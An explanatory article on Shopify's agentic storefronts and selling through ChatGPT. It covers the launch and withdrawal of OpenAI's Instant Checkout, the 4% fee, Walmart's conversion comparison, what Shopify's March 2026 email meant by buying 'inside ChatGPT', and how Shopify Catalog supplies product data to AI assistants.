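# Shopify's agentic storefronts and selling through ChatGPT

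## Shopify, ChatGPT and the withdrawal of Instant Checkout

Shopify is a Canadian company that rents out software that businesses use to run online shops. The software provides product pages, a shopping cart, a way to take payment, and a record of stock and orders. Shopify has millions of these customers, which it calls merchants. They sell under their own names and usually on their own websites, so a shopper who buys make-up from Glossier or shapewear from Skims may never notice that Shopify's software processed the order.

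People used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to look for products before they could buy them there. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay without leaving the conversation, and announced that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon take part. It withdrew the feature in March 2026. That same month Shopify told its merchants by email that shoppers would soon find and buy their products inside ChatGPT. The two announcements did not conflict, because under Shopify's new plan ChatGPT would show the products and shoppers would pay on the merchant's own site.

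### How Shopify earns its money

Merchants pay Shopify a fixed subscription and fees that rise with their sales. The most familiar of these fees is the charge for processing cards through Shopify Payments, its own payment service. *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, by the research firm Forrester, puts this charge at commonly 2.9% of the order plus 30 cents, about what card payments cost elsewhere. On a $100 order, that is $3.20. Merchants who use another payment processor pay Shopify an extra 2%, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026).

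Shopify gains whenever its merchants sell more, wherever the shopper came from. The Keyword, a news site, reported that Shopify adds no charge of its own for sales that come through ChatGPT. It doesn't need one, because it already collects its usual fee when a shopper who starts with a chatbot pays at the merchant's usual checkout.

The checkout is the last step of a purchase, where the shopper enters an address, picks a delivery option, sees the total with tax and pays. Shopify's gross merchandise volume, or GMV, is the total value of what merchants sell through it in a given period. GMV is far larger than Shopify's revenue, since a $100 order adds $100 to GMV but only a few dollars to revenue. The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase, so a shop with 20 purchases from 1,000 visits has a rate of 2%. A retailer that runs its own checkout can try to raise this rate,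 for instance by saving customers' cards and addresses, which is one reason retailers care so much about who runs the checkout.

### What OpenAI launched

Before Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's shopping suggestions linked to merchants' websites, where the shopper had to finish the purchase, much as with a Google search, as Kahn explained in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). On 29 September 2025 OpenAI added a "Buy" button.

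OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how Instant Checkout worked. When a user asked a shopping question, such as one about running shoes under $100, ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If a product supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, delivery address and payment details to complete the purchase. ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card they had on file. The user had to approve each step.

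Stripe, a payments company, provided the payment technology. According to Stripe, once the buyer had chosen a way to pay, it issued a "Shared Payment Token", a digital stand-in for the card that is valid for only one merchant and one cart total. ChatGPT could then start a payment without exposing the card details by passing this token to the merchant's system. The merchant accepted or declined the order, charged the token, calculated and paid the sales tax, and shipped the goods. OpenAI and Stripe published the message format as an open standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

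Under this arrangement the merchant remained the merchant of record, the legal seller responsible for tax, refunds and complaints. OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a personal shopper who passes messages between the buyer and the merchant.

OpenAI said that the fee it charged merchants did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them on factors including price, availability, quality and whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. A merchant that had not enabled it could therefore rank below a competitor selling the same product.

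On the first day, users could do much less than the announcement described. The feature worked only for US users buying from US sellers on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, and it handled one item per order. Shopify's merchants were "coming soon", and OpenAI promised larger carts and more countries after that. Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that it was joining. A Shopify spokesperson told Aleksandra Sagan of the Canadian newsroom The Logic that Glossier and Skims were among the first Shopify merchants to try the new tools in November (*Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened*, 2026).

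Shopify merchants had to use Shopify Payments for orders placed in the chat. Those orders appeared in the merchant's Shopify records along with all the others. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* described this as a real advantage over competing systems.

### The 4% fee

At launch, OpenAI said only that merchants paid "a small fee" on completed purchases. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* added that OpenAI would refund the fee if the buyer returned the product. In January 2026, The Information, citing a Shopify spokesperson, reported that merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale made through the ChatGPT checkout, on top of Shopify's own charges, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

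On a $100 order, the merchant would owe OpenAI $4.00 and Shopify $3.20, a total of 7.2%. The share is higher on smaller orders because 30 cents of the fee is fixed, so a $20 order would incur $1.68 in fees, or 8.4%. Shopifreaks warned that merchants using an outside payment processor would pay still more, but this could not have happened if Forrester was right that ChatGPT orders required Shopify Payments.

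The 4% fee might be a bargain for a merchant who would otherwise have had to buy an advertisement to win the order, but it gains the merchant nothing if the customer would have come anyway. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* (2026) listed two rival chatbots, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, as free for now.

Merchants could also opt out of each AI platform separately, according to Ann Gehan, the reporter who broke the story, quoted in InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026). Their products would still appear in the chatbot's answers, with links to their own websites. Gehan said that most Shopify merchants could sell directly in the chatbots from 26 January, but ChatGPT never opened to most of them. Shopify's counts in February and March ranged from about a dozen merchants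 to about thirty.

### March 2026

In the first week of March, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back its plan to put checkouts inside ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told its reporters that purchases would take place in ChatGPT apps that retailers build and run themselves, and no longer from the product listings in ChatGPT's answers. Hospitality Today's *OpenAI scales back in-ChatGPT shopping plans* (2026), published on 5 March, discussed what the change meant for hotels.

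On the evening of 4 March, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of its AI products, told investors much the same at a Morgan Stanley conference. The transcript, Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), records Danker calling checkout in ChatGPT "the most rudimentary version" of the experience and "a very temporary moment in time", and saying it would be gone within a month. Walmart evidently had its replacement well under way before the public knew that checkout in ChatGPT was ending.

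OpenAI then told the broadcaster CNBC, in a statement relayed by Retail Insight Network, that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly". This was a fair description of Walmart's plans but a poor one of the change for Shopify's merchants, most of whom were never going to build a ChatGPT app. Shopify confirmed that their customers would find products in the chatbot and then pay in the merchant's own online store, which would open in a browser within the ChatGPT phone app or in a new tab on a computer. Etsy was working on an app but had not settled on it. For most small sellers, the change was a move back towards the links that ChatGPT had offered before September, with a smoother handover to the store on phones.

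OpenAI's own announcement came on 24 March, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Most of it concerned new ways to find products, such as visual browsing, side-by-side comparison and searching with an uploaded photo. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large retailers were now sending their product data to ChatGPT, and Shopify was sending its merchants' data without any work on their part. The announcement covered the withdrawal in one sentence, which said that the first version of Instant Checkout had lacked "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on discovery. Three weeks earlier, checkout had been due to move into apps, but the announcement described apps as an option for merchants who wanted to experiment.

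That may have been wise. Six days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that app makers described a sluggish start. There were more than 300 apps, but users had trouble finding them, and the partner companies had limited what the apps could do.

The fee disappeared along with the button. Sagan reported on 1 April that OpenAI's 4% was gone.

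Other companies were still pursuing in-chat checkout. On the same day as OpenAI's post, the clothing chain Gap said it would let people buy its products directly within Gemini. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) centred on this contrast.

### Why it ended

The only reason OpenAI gave in its own announcement is "flexibility", which could mean almost anything. Reporters and analysts have offered more specific explanations, but some are much better supported than others.

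The most repeated explanation is that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there. It comes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the project and, in the same passage, called the reasons for the change "unclear". Survey evidence is consistent with this explanation. In March 2026 Forrester asked members of its online research panel in the US, the UK and Canada who regularly use AI chatbots and similar tools what they use them for. Asking general questions and researching products were the most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common.

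But hardly anyone had been able to complete a purchase, because only Etsy, Walmart and a handful of Shopify brands offered Instant Checkout. Low demand or too few participating shops could explain the survey result equally well. An earlier Forrester survey, from December 2025, suggests that only a minority of people even looked for products in ChatGPT. Among US online adults, 35% of Generation Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Generation X had done so in the previous month, with older people in single digits.

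Leigh McKenzie, who works on online visibility at the marketing-software company Semrush, argued in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed* that people might look and not buy because they fall back on the checkouts they trust, such as Apple Pay or Amazon's one-click button. The explanation is plausible, but McKenzie gave no data for it.

Shopify's own counts show that few merchants had joined, but people disagree about who was responsible. Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, said at a conference in March that the company was "waiting for the agentic applications to continue opening the doors", which attributes the delay to the AI companies. McKenzie pointed to the work of keeping prices and stock levels consistent and current across tens of millions of products, a problem that took Google about a decade. Forrester had seen chatbots showing items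 that were out of stock, and exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell that way. OpenAI had good reason not to add a million merchants if it could not keep listings accurate for a few.

The claim about sales tax is the weakest. The Keyword reported that OpenAI had not built the systems it needed to collect tax across the US states, but gave no source. According to Stripe's launch announcement, the merchant calculated and remitted the tax, and according to OpenAI's, the merchant remained the merchant of record. Under that design, OpenAI had no tax to collect. A milder version of the claim might still be right, because rates differ from state to state and often from town to town, and each merchant's system had to supply the figure in time for ChatGPT to show a correct total before the user confirmed. Nobody has published evidence that this step failed, and Etsy's sellers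 had been taking orders through the feature for five months.

The one-item cart, by contrast, is documented. OpenAI announced the limit at launch and promised to lift it. In March 2026, according to Retail Insight Network, Google's competing service could already put several items in a basket and recognise loyalty members, while OpenAI had not fully delivered either feature. The limit hardly matters to a seller of handmade earrings, but it was a serious defect for Walmart, because its customers add things to a cart over the course of a week and many pay for a membership that lowers their delivery costs. Danker told the investors that the new version would bundle whatever a customer found in ChatGPT with the rest of that week's order. No one has measured how many sales were lost because of the limit.

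Retailers also complained that they had too little information about shoppers and too little control over the shopping experience, which may be closest to what OpenAI meant by flexibility. An Etsy spokesperson told CNBC that Instant Checkout mainly let the company see a transaction after it had happened. An app could show Etsy more about the shopper earlier and give it more control over how shopping looked and felt. Danker's case for Walmart's new version also rested largely on knowing who the customer is and choosing which items to show and in what order.

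This explanation is better sourced than the others, because the people giving it spoke on the record for their companies. It also holds whether or not shoppers liked the button. OpenAI needed large retailers, those retailers wanted to use their own checkouts, and a 4% fee on a small number of orders was little to lose. Retailers would be expected to say that they should control checkout, but OpenAI responded by handing it back to them, as it would if it believed them.

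### Walmart's comparison

Walmart is the only company that has published a figure for how well Instant Checkout sold. As Goodwin describes in *Walmart*, an article for the trade site Search Engine Land, the company offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, while ChatGPT users had to click through to its website to buy its other products. Purchases inside the chat converted at one-third the rate of click-throughs. Walmart's Danker gave this figure to the magazine Wired, which published it on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*. Danker called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying" and confirmed that Walmart was dropping Instant Checkout.

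Both groups of shoppers started in ChatGPT, so the comparison is between two ways of completing a purchase. It doesn't show how ChatGPT users compare with people who go to Walmart's site directly. As a hypothetical illustration, if 3 in every 100 shoppers who clicked through went on to buy, then about 1 in 100 bought in the chat. Walmart has released neither the actual rates nor the number of orders behind them.

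Walmart also compared two different sets of products, rather than splitting similar shoppers evenly between the two checkouts. The 200,000 products in the chat were a tiny part of a range that Danker put at nearly half a billion items. If they happened to be things that people deliberate over, they would have converted poorly anywhere.

The rates also depend on whom Walmart counted. Someone who clicks through to a shop has already shown some interest, unlike someone who only sees a "Buy" button in an answer. If Walmart measured the in-chat rate from everyone who saw the button, part of the gap comes from this difference and not from how pleasant the checkout was. Neither Goodwin nor PPC Land explained what Walmart counted as a visit.

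Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that the two top items from Walmart on ChatGPT were vitamin supplements and protein supplements, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) also reported. In the search box of Walmart's own app, the top items were bananas, bread, milk and eggs. Danker guessed that many of the supplement orders grew out of conversations about something else, such as what to expect after starting a GLP-1 weight-loss drug. Danker did not separate the orders paid for in the chat from those finished on Walmart's site. But people do buy protein powder on its own, so the one-item cart may not explain the whole shortfall.

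Danker also had a replacement to promote. When the figure came out, Walmart was about to put Sparky, its own shopping assistant, inside ChatGPT, and a bad result for the old checkout made the new one look better. Still, product mix and counting rules seem unlikely to explain the whole threefold gap, so the in-chat checkout probably did sell worse. The exact ratio deserves little weight, and it applies to Instant Checkout as OpenAI had built it by then, with one item per order and no link to a Walmart account.

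Walmart still lets shoppers pay without leaving ChatGPT, but it now handles the checkout itself. When a customer taps a Walmart product in an answer, Sparky opens in the same window. The customer logs in, finds the cart they had already started, and pays through Walmart's system.

### Chronology, September 2025 to November 2026

- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI launches Instant Checkout with US Etsy sellers and says that more than a million Shopify merchants will follow.
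- **14 October 2025:** Walmart announces that it will join.
- **November 2025:** Walmart puts about 200,000 products into Instant Checkout. Glossier and Skims begin testing Shopify's tools.
- **January 2026:** Shopify confirms OpenAI's 4% fee.
- **4 March 2026:** Danker tells investors that Walmart's in-chat checkout is temporary.
- **By 5 March 2026:** The Information reports that OpenAI is scaling back checkout in ChatGPT.
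- **6 March 2026:** Shopify confirms to Forrester that it still sends merchants' product data to ChatGPT.
- **11 March 2026:** The Information reports that OpenAI's commerce work now centres on retailers' apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.
- **18 March 2026:** Wired publishes Walmart's conversion comparison.
- **24 March 2026:** OpenAI confirms that merchants will use their own checkouts. Shopify says that millions of merchants can now sell in AI chats.
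- **18 September 2026:** Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner for advertising in ChatGPT, as Nichols reports in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (2026).
- **28 September 2026:** Shopify opens its checkout to AI agents that work in a shopper's browser, as McSaveney reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). The agent can place the order once the shopper agrees.
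- **2 October 2026:** Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, reports that a default setting shared eligible merchants' products with Meta on launch day.
- **14 October 2026:** Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026) covers a new Shopify service through which agents can search more than a billion products and, with the consumer's authorisation, buy them.
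- **11 November 2026:** EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) describes a trial of Business Hub, where verified companies manage their profiles in ChatGPT.
- **13 November 2026:** OpenAI announces a way for its agents to pay with the user's approval, at first for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

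## What buying "inside ChatGPT" meant in the March 2026 email

On Wednesday 11 March 2026, about a week after the first reports that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout, Shopify told its merchants by email, "Coming later in March: ChatGPT in Agentic Storefronts." Agentic storefronts are Shopify's feature for supplying merchants' product data to AI assistants and recording the resulting orders. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) quotes the email, and Shopify confirmed it.

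The email's key sentence was "Buyers can find your products and complete purchases inside ChatGPT." Shopify added that the channel would "launch by default for your store", so a merchant who ignored the email would be taking part. It said merchants could change the channel's settings in their admin, the control panel for running the shop. The email also linked to updated terms of service for the feature, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

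The email's phrase "complete purchases inside ChatGPT" literally describes Instant Checkout, and merchants had good reason to read it that way. In September 2025, Shopify (2025) had told them that they would sell through ChatGPT conversations with "no links or redirects". But OpenAI gave Modern Retail a much looser interpretation of the phrase: shoppers could discover products for purchase in ChatGPT, but Instant Checkout would not complete the sale.

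Shopify said buyers would typically pay in the merchant's own online store. The store would open in an in-app browser (a web page shown within the ChatGPT app) on a phone and in a separate tab on a desktop. Shopify's checkout would process the payment either way, and the order would appear in the merchant's admin like any other.

Under the new plan, merchants did not pay OpenAI's 4% fee, and buyers saw the shop and could order more than one item at a time. A merchant who read the email literally would have expected the opposite on all three points. The wording made the channel sound more novel than it was and, for many merchants, worse.

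### From the email to the launch

Shopify had already taken down its earlier description of the partnership. Forrester noticed in early March that Shopify's page about selling in ChatGPT redirected to the company's homepage, and Digital Commerce 360 found the same on 16 and 17 March. Google's search results still showed the old text, which told merchants that they would appear in ChatGPT "right where buyers are ready to spend". The redirect seems to have come before the email, so it probably had more to do with the end of Instant Checkout than with second thoughts about the email's wording. Still, merchants couldn't use that page to find out what "inside ChatGPT" meant.

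On the day of the email, The Information reported that Shopify had no plans to build a ChatGPT app, according to Modern Retail. Shopify also told its merchants that they didn't need to build apps. OpenAI, by contrast, was telling reporters that purchases would move into apps and, according to PYMNTS, that apps would give merchants greater control.

Neither report gives Shopify's reason, but its business structure suggests one. Walmart sells under one name, so a Walmart app makes sense to shoppers. Shopify's merchants sell under their own names, and a Shopify app would have put a company most shoppers have never dealt with between them and the shop. Opening each merchant's existing site avoided this, and nobody had to build anything.

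Shopify later released connectors for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as The Keyword reported. These let merchants manage their stores by chat. They aren't useful to shoppers, so they don't contradict the report about the app.

The new channel opened on 24 March, within the month Shopify had promised. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, announced it in a LinkedIn video, which Digital Commerce 360 (2026) described. When a shopper asks for a recommendation, ChatGPT shows products. If the shopper decides to buy one, the merchant's mobile shop opens in a browser that slides up over the chat. "The purchase happens on the merchant's own storefront through an in-app browser," Finkelstein said. Subscriptions, bundles and the merchant's usual payment methods carried over.

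In OpenAI's announcement the same day, Mani Fazeli, a vice-president at Shopify, described the in-app browser the same way. Neither Fazeli's statement nor the quoted parts of Finkelstein's mentioned the desktop tab.

The launch matched the email on timing and the default setting, at least for merchants who sold to buyers in the United States, but it did not deliver the literal promise of a purchase completed inside ChatGPT. Finkelstein's sentence about the merchant's own storefront would have been more useful to merchants thirteen days earlier, when the email went out.

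### Four ways to complete a purchase

Much of the confusion comes from using "inside ChatGPT" to describe four different arrangements that ChatGPT has offered since September 2025. They differ in whose page the shopper sees, who takes the payment and who gets the customer's details.

| Arrangement | Whose page the shopper sees | Who takes payment | Who holds the customer's details |
|---|---|---|---|
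| In-chat checkout | The assistant's | The merchant, using payment details that the assistant passes on | The assistant's owner; the merchant receives what the order requires |
| Merchant's site in an in-app browser | The merchant's, in a window over the chat | The merchant, through its usual checkout | The merchant |
| Merchant's site in a new browser tab | The merchant's, in the shopper's own browser | The merchant, through its usual checkout | The merchant |
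| Retailer's own app within ChatGPT | The retailer's, displayed in ChatGPT's window | The retailer, through its own payment system | The retailer, through the shopper's account |

In-chat checkout means that the shopper pays within the assistant's interface, as with Instant Checkout. With the shopper's permission, OpenAI gave the merchant only the information needed to complete an Instant Checkout order. OpenAI may have kept Instant Checkout open to some companies after March. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that OpenAI's documentation still described it as available to approved partners, although the documentation may have been out of date.

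Other assistants offer Shopify's merchants in-chat checkout, which Shopify calls direct checkout. Under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, last updated on 6 October 2026, the company that runs the assistant can restyle Shopify's checkout to match its own branding. The merchant's delivery options, payment methods and invitation to join a mailing list may not carry over. Shopify may also give that company the customer's personal information so that it can process the order, report on delivery and check for fraud.

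With an in-app browser, the merchant keeps all of this because the shopper is on the merchant's ordinary site. Even a brand that runs its website elsewhere and uses Shopify only to send product data to assistants takes payment through its existing processor. Shopify explained this in an April guide, reprinted as eCommerce Fastlane's *Agentic Commerce on Shopify* (2026).

The merchant learns the customer's name, address and email at the checkout, as it would from any visitor. OpenAI still has the conversation, and Shopify's terms don't limit what an assistant's owner does with data it collects directly from its own users. In Shopify's guide, a shopper asks for a birthday present for a 10-year-old who likes art. If that shopper buys a paint set through the in-app browser, the merchant gets the delivery address but not the child's age or interests, which OpenAI has from the conversation.

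A new browser tab shows the same site with the same checkout, only in a different window. ChatGPT's shopping links worked this way before September 2025, although the product information behind them has since improved.

A retailer's own app within ChatGPT is harder to classify because the shopper stays in ChatGPT's window, as with in-chat checkout, but the retailer designs the screens and runs the payment. Walmart's app opened in web browsers on 24 March, with phones to follow, and kept desktop shoppers inside ChatGPT. Shopify's desktop shoppers began leaving ChatGPT for another tab the same day.

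### The same purchase on a phone and on a desktop

Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for a cabin suitcase and chooses one from a Shopify merchant. On a phone, the merchant's site slides up over the conversation. The shopper checks the measurements, adds the suitcase to the cart and pays, perhaps with Shop Pay, a Shopify service that stores a card and address for use in many shops. When the shopper closes the window, the conversation is still there.

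On a desktop, the shopper clicks on the same suitcase and a second tab opens, with the merchant's web address at the top. The product page, the cart and the payment are the same. The conversation stays open in the first tab.

The merchant receives the same order for the same money in both cases, and Shopify earns the same fee. The merchant's shop took both orders, so neither purchase happened "inside ChatGPT" if the phrase refers to the software that took the order. If it refers to the app on the screen, the phone purchase happened inside ChatGPT and the desktop purchase did not.

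OpenAI's interpretation only requires that shoppers be able to find the product in ChatGPT, so both purchases would count as inside ChatGPT. But so would purchases of any product that ChatGPT linked to before it had a "Buy" button, which means the email would have told merchants nothing new about how people would buy.

With the in-app browser, a phone shopper doesn't have to switch apps, and can close the page and ask ChatGPT another question. But in-app browsers often lack the logins saved in the shopper's usual browser, so the shop may not recognise a returning customer. Shop Pay reduces that problem for people who already use it.

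Shopify continued to describe the arrangement loosely after the launch. In its April guide, it wrote that shoppers could complete a purchase "without needing to navigate to the merchant's storefront", and it included purchases made in an in-app browser. A few paragraphs later, it explained that ChatGPT's in-app browser opens the merchant's online store. The two statements are consistent only if "navigate" means finding the store unaided.

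A later Shopify marketing page, *Agentic Storefronts*, tells merchants that shoppers in "ChatGPT, Gemini, and more" can buy "without leaving the chat". This is accurate for assistants with in-chat checkout, but overstated for ChatGPT on a phone and wrong for ChatGPT on a desktop. OpenAI's help page, *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*, says that users check out on the merchant's online store.

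### Whether it counts as agentic commerce

In AI, an agent is a system that acts on someone's behalf, so "agentic commerce" suggests that software does at least part of the buying. Companies use the term much more loosely. Forrester complained in March that people across the market were giving it "endlessly different definitions".

Shopify's definition of agentic commerce changed along with the product. In September 2025 Shopify described it as "enabling transactions directly within AI conversations". The desktop version of the new ChatGPT channel plainly doesn't meet that definition, and the phone version meets it only if a shop in a window over the conversation counts as being within it. By April 2026, according to the guide that eCommerce Fastlane reprinted, an AI agent only had to handle "some or all" of the steps of finding a product, comparing it with others and buying it. ChatGPT easily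 meets this later definition, and a search engine that compares prices and links to shops very nearly does too.

Sceptics made more or less this case. Forrester argued that when an assistant sends people to a merchant's website to order, it is making a referral, as search engines always have. After the launch, Paul Drecksler, who edits an e-commerce newsletter, reached a similar view in Shopifreaks' *Shopify stores are now shoppable inside ChatGPT (again, LOL)* (2026). Drecksler would not call the new arrangement agentic commerce and suggested "agentic discovery" with an embedded checkout, but still thought it better than Instant Checkout because it gave merchants more control over how people shopped with them.

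Dolphin Research's *SHOP (Trans): Agentic Commerce Won't Disintermediate SHOP* (2026) summarises Shopify's earnings call on 5 May. On the call, management argued that ChatGPT's in-app browser effectively presents a Shopify storefront within the chat, and that Shopify earns the same from a purchase there as from any other purchase in a merchant's store. This was a good answer to the analysts' questions about whether AI assistants would push Shopify into the background or change how it makes money.

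It is a weaker answer to the sceptics, who were asking who does the buying. ChatGPT does nothing more once the page opens in the in-app browser. The shopper still chooses the product, goes through the checkout and presses the button to pay.

Instant Checkout fit the name somewhat better. ChatGPT had little autonomy because the shopper had to confirm every step, and Forrester thought the label overstated what assistants were doing even then. But ChatGPT did pass the order and the payment token to the merchant. That was the only part of the purchase it handled, and it ended when OpenAI withdrew the feature. Walmart's app falls somewhere between the two, since Walmart's assistant can help fill the cart but the customer still logs in and pays.

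Some products later in 2026 fitted the term much better. Until 28 September, an agent working in a shopper's browser could only search a Shopify store and fill a cart. Since then, McSaveney reported, it can also change the delivery address, choose a shipping option and apply a discount code. It can then place the order, but only after the buyer confirms it, according to *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026). Shop MCP, the service for shopping agents that Shopify launched in October, does not require the shopper to sign in, according to *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (EconoTimes, 2026).

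In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay without access to the user's actual card details. Every purchase requires a security check. OpenAI designed the wallet so that businesses could accept these payments with their existing systems.

These are cases of delegated purchasing, in which the agent places the order itself with the shopper's permission. The March email conflated where the checkout opens with whether an agent places the order, though the two have little to do with each other. An agent can buy a suitcase on an ordinary website that has no connection with ChatGPT's product listings, and a person can buy one themselves in ChatGPT's in-app browser. The sceptics were right about the arrangement that Shopify launched in March, in which ChatGPT helped people find products that they then bought in the usual way.

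## How an agentic storefront works

ChatGPT can recommend a Shopify merchant's product because Shopify sends it the details the merchant entered when listing the product. In a hypothetical example, a parent with three small children and a sedan asks ChatGPT for a car seat narrow enough to fit three across the back, and a small baby-goods shop on Shopify sells one that is 17 inches wide for $249. Shopify and OpenAI document most of the steps between the question and the order.

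### From listing to catalog record

The shop lists the seat as usual, without writing a separate listing for ChatGPT. The listing has a title, description, photos, category, price and stock count. If the seat comes in grey and black, those are its variants, the versions a shopper must choose between.

Shopify then adds the listing to Shopify Catalog, its structured and regularly updated database of merchants' products. Shopify says it files each product under a standard classification and infers missing attributes, such as material or age group, when the listing is clear enough. In its example, a product listed only as a "pajama set" becomes children's cotton sleepwear in particular sizes. Some inferences come from sales data. According to Shopify's guide to agentic commerce, Catalog might identify a candle listed under home decor as a popular Mother's Day gift because of how people buy it.

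Catalog also groups offers of the same product. If a dozen shops sell this car seat, an assistant should get one product with a dozen sellers, which makes it easier to compare prices.

The parent cares most about width, and a shop can easily leave it out or show it only in a photo. Shopify's software might still infer the width, but Shopify's developer page *About Catalogs* warns that inferred fields can be missing or inaccurate. Merchants can't edit every inferred attribute directly. According to Shopify's Help Center, they can choose where Catalog gets the title and description, so a shop that keeps its measurements in a custom field could have Catalog use that field. For most shops, it would be simpler to type "17 inches wide" near the top of the description.

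### A catalog query compared with a web page

Without Catalog, an assistant can scrape the shop's product page, which means copying the text from a page designed for people. It then has to work out whether "17 inches" refers to the seat or the box, whether $249 is the current price or the price before a sale, and whether the shop has sold out of grey. If the assistant saved its copy last week, all of this may be out of date.

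A catalog query returns the same facts in labelled fields. Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP* documents three kinds of request made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. A search finds products that match a description. A lookup fetches fresh data on up to 50 products that the assistant has already identified. The third request gets the full details of one product, including which combinations of options the seller has in stock.

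For the car seat, the assistant might search for "narrow car seat 17 inches wide" and limit results to items that are in stock, cost no more than $300 and can be delivered to the United States. It could add a note that the customer needs to fit three seats across a sedan. Catalog would return ten products by default, each with a description, a price range, images and, where available, a customer rating.

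Each variant has its own price and stock status, including whether stock is running low. It also comes with the seller's name, a link to the refund policy and a link that opens the seller's checkout with the item already in the cart. An assistant can therefore, without opening the shop's website, tell the parent that black is available and grey is not.

The basic filters include price, category, condition and delivery area, but not width. Shopify says assistants can also filter by some attributes, such as shoe size. For the car seat, the match probably depends on the search words and on the assistant reading the descriptions that come back. Even with an accurate seat width, ChatGPT needs the car's measurements to tell whether three seats will fit. Catalog has no information about the parent's sedan, so ChatGPT has to find those measurements elsewhere or ask.

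The greatest practical advantage over scraping is fresher data. *About Catalogs* lets developers store a product's title and description for up to 24 hours, but its price and availability for only 10 minutes. It also forbids them to harvest the catalog in bulk. They need consent from Shopify or the merchant to use the results to build a standing product database or train AI models.

### ChatGPT may be using a copy

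Any developer whose software identifies itself to Shopify can make these requests, but ChatGPT may not get its product data this way. Shopify's guide says the company sends product data to every connected platform "in real time", while OpenAI's shopping help page warns that changes to prices and shipping terms may take a while to appear in ChatGPT. That delay would be odd if ChatGPT checked Catalog for every question.

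A merchant whose US shop lists about 21,000 motorcycle parts described a sudden loss of ChatGPT traffic in a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog (search + lookup verified)* (2026). Through 24 July, ChatGPT sent the shop between 3 and 11 visits a day. The next day those visits fell almost to zero, and they were still near zero a month later, while the shop's other traffic held up.

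The merchant then ran the same search in Catalog and ChatGPT. Catalog listed one of the shop's tyres fourth out of 20, in stock at $133.99. ChatGPT's shopping results listed ten sellers of that tyre, including several Shopify merchants, but not this shop, even though its price would have been the second lowest. The links to the other Shopify merchants had tags containing the words "feed" and "openai_catalog".

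Most likely, Shopify sends OpenAI a copy of the product data, OpenAI searches that copy, and this shop had dropped out of it. ChatGPT may instead have queried Catalog and then filtered out the shop, but the tags on the links fit the first explanation better. The merchant suspected a stricter data format that OpenAI had introduced a few days before the visits stopped, or a rule against shops that don't deliver to every state. The post is one merchant's account and doesn't establish either cause.

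The merchant also had trouble finding anyone to investigate. Shopify's support staff said the products were reaching ChatGPT and suggested asking OpenAI. OpenAI's help page for Shopify merchants says OpenAI's support staff can't manage product catalogs, shop settings or order reports, and refers merchants to Shopify.

### What ChatGPT decides

Shopify supplies the data, and ChatGPT determines whether to show a product, where to place it and how to describe it. Shopify's Help Center says that each AI channel controls the final ranking and wording, and that a product in Catalog may not appear in an answer at all. This is more accurate than Shopify's promise when it first announced agentic storefronts, which was that merchants would control "exactly how and where your brand shows up".

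According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, as of 5 December 2026, ChatGPT chooses products first and then sellers. It picks products that seem relevant based on the question, anything it remembers about the user, product data and other material from the web. If a parent shopping for a car seat mentions a budget of $300, ChatGPT gives price more weight. It also considers how the model would have answered before searching, so a well-known car seat may have an advantage over an obscure one with equally good data.

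Once the parent selects a seat, ChatGPT may list several merchants that sell it. It ranks them on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. The last factor could put the manufacturer's own shop above the baby-goods shop when both charge the same price. ChatGPT's first answer usually shows the first listed merchant's price, which may not be the lowest. ChatGPT can mark a cheaper offer as "Best price".

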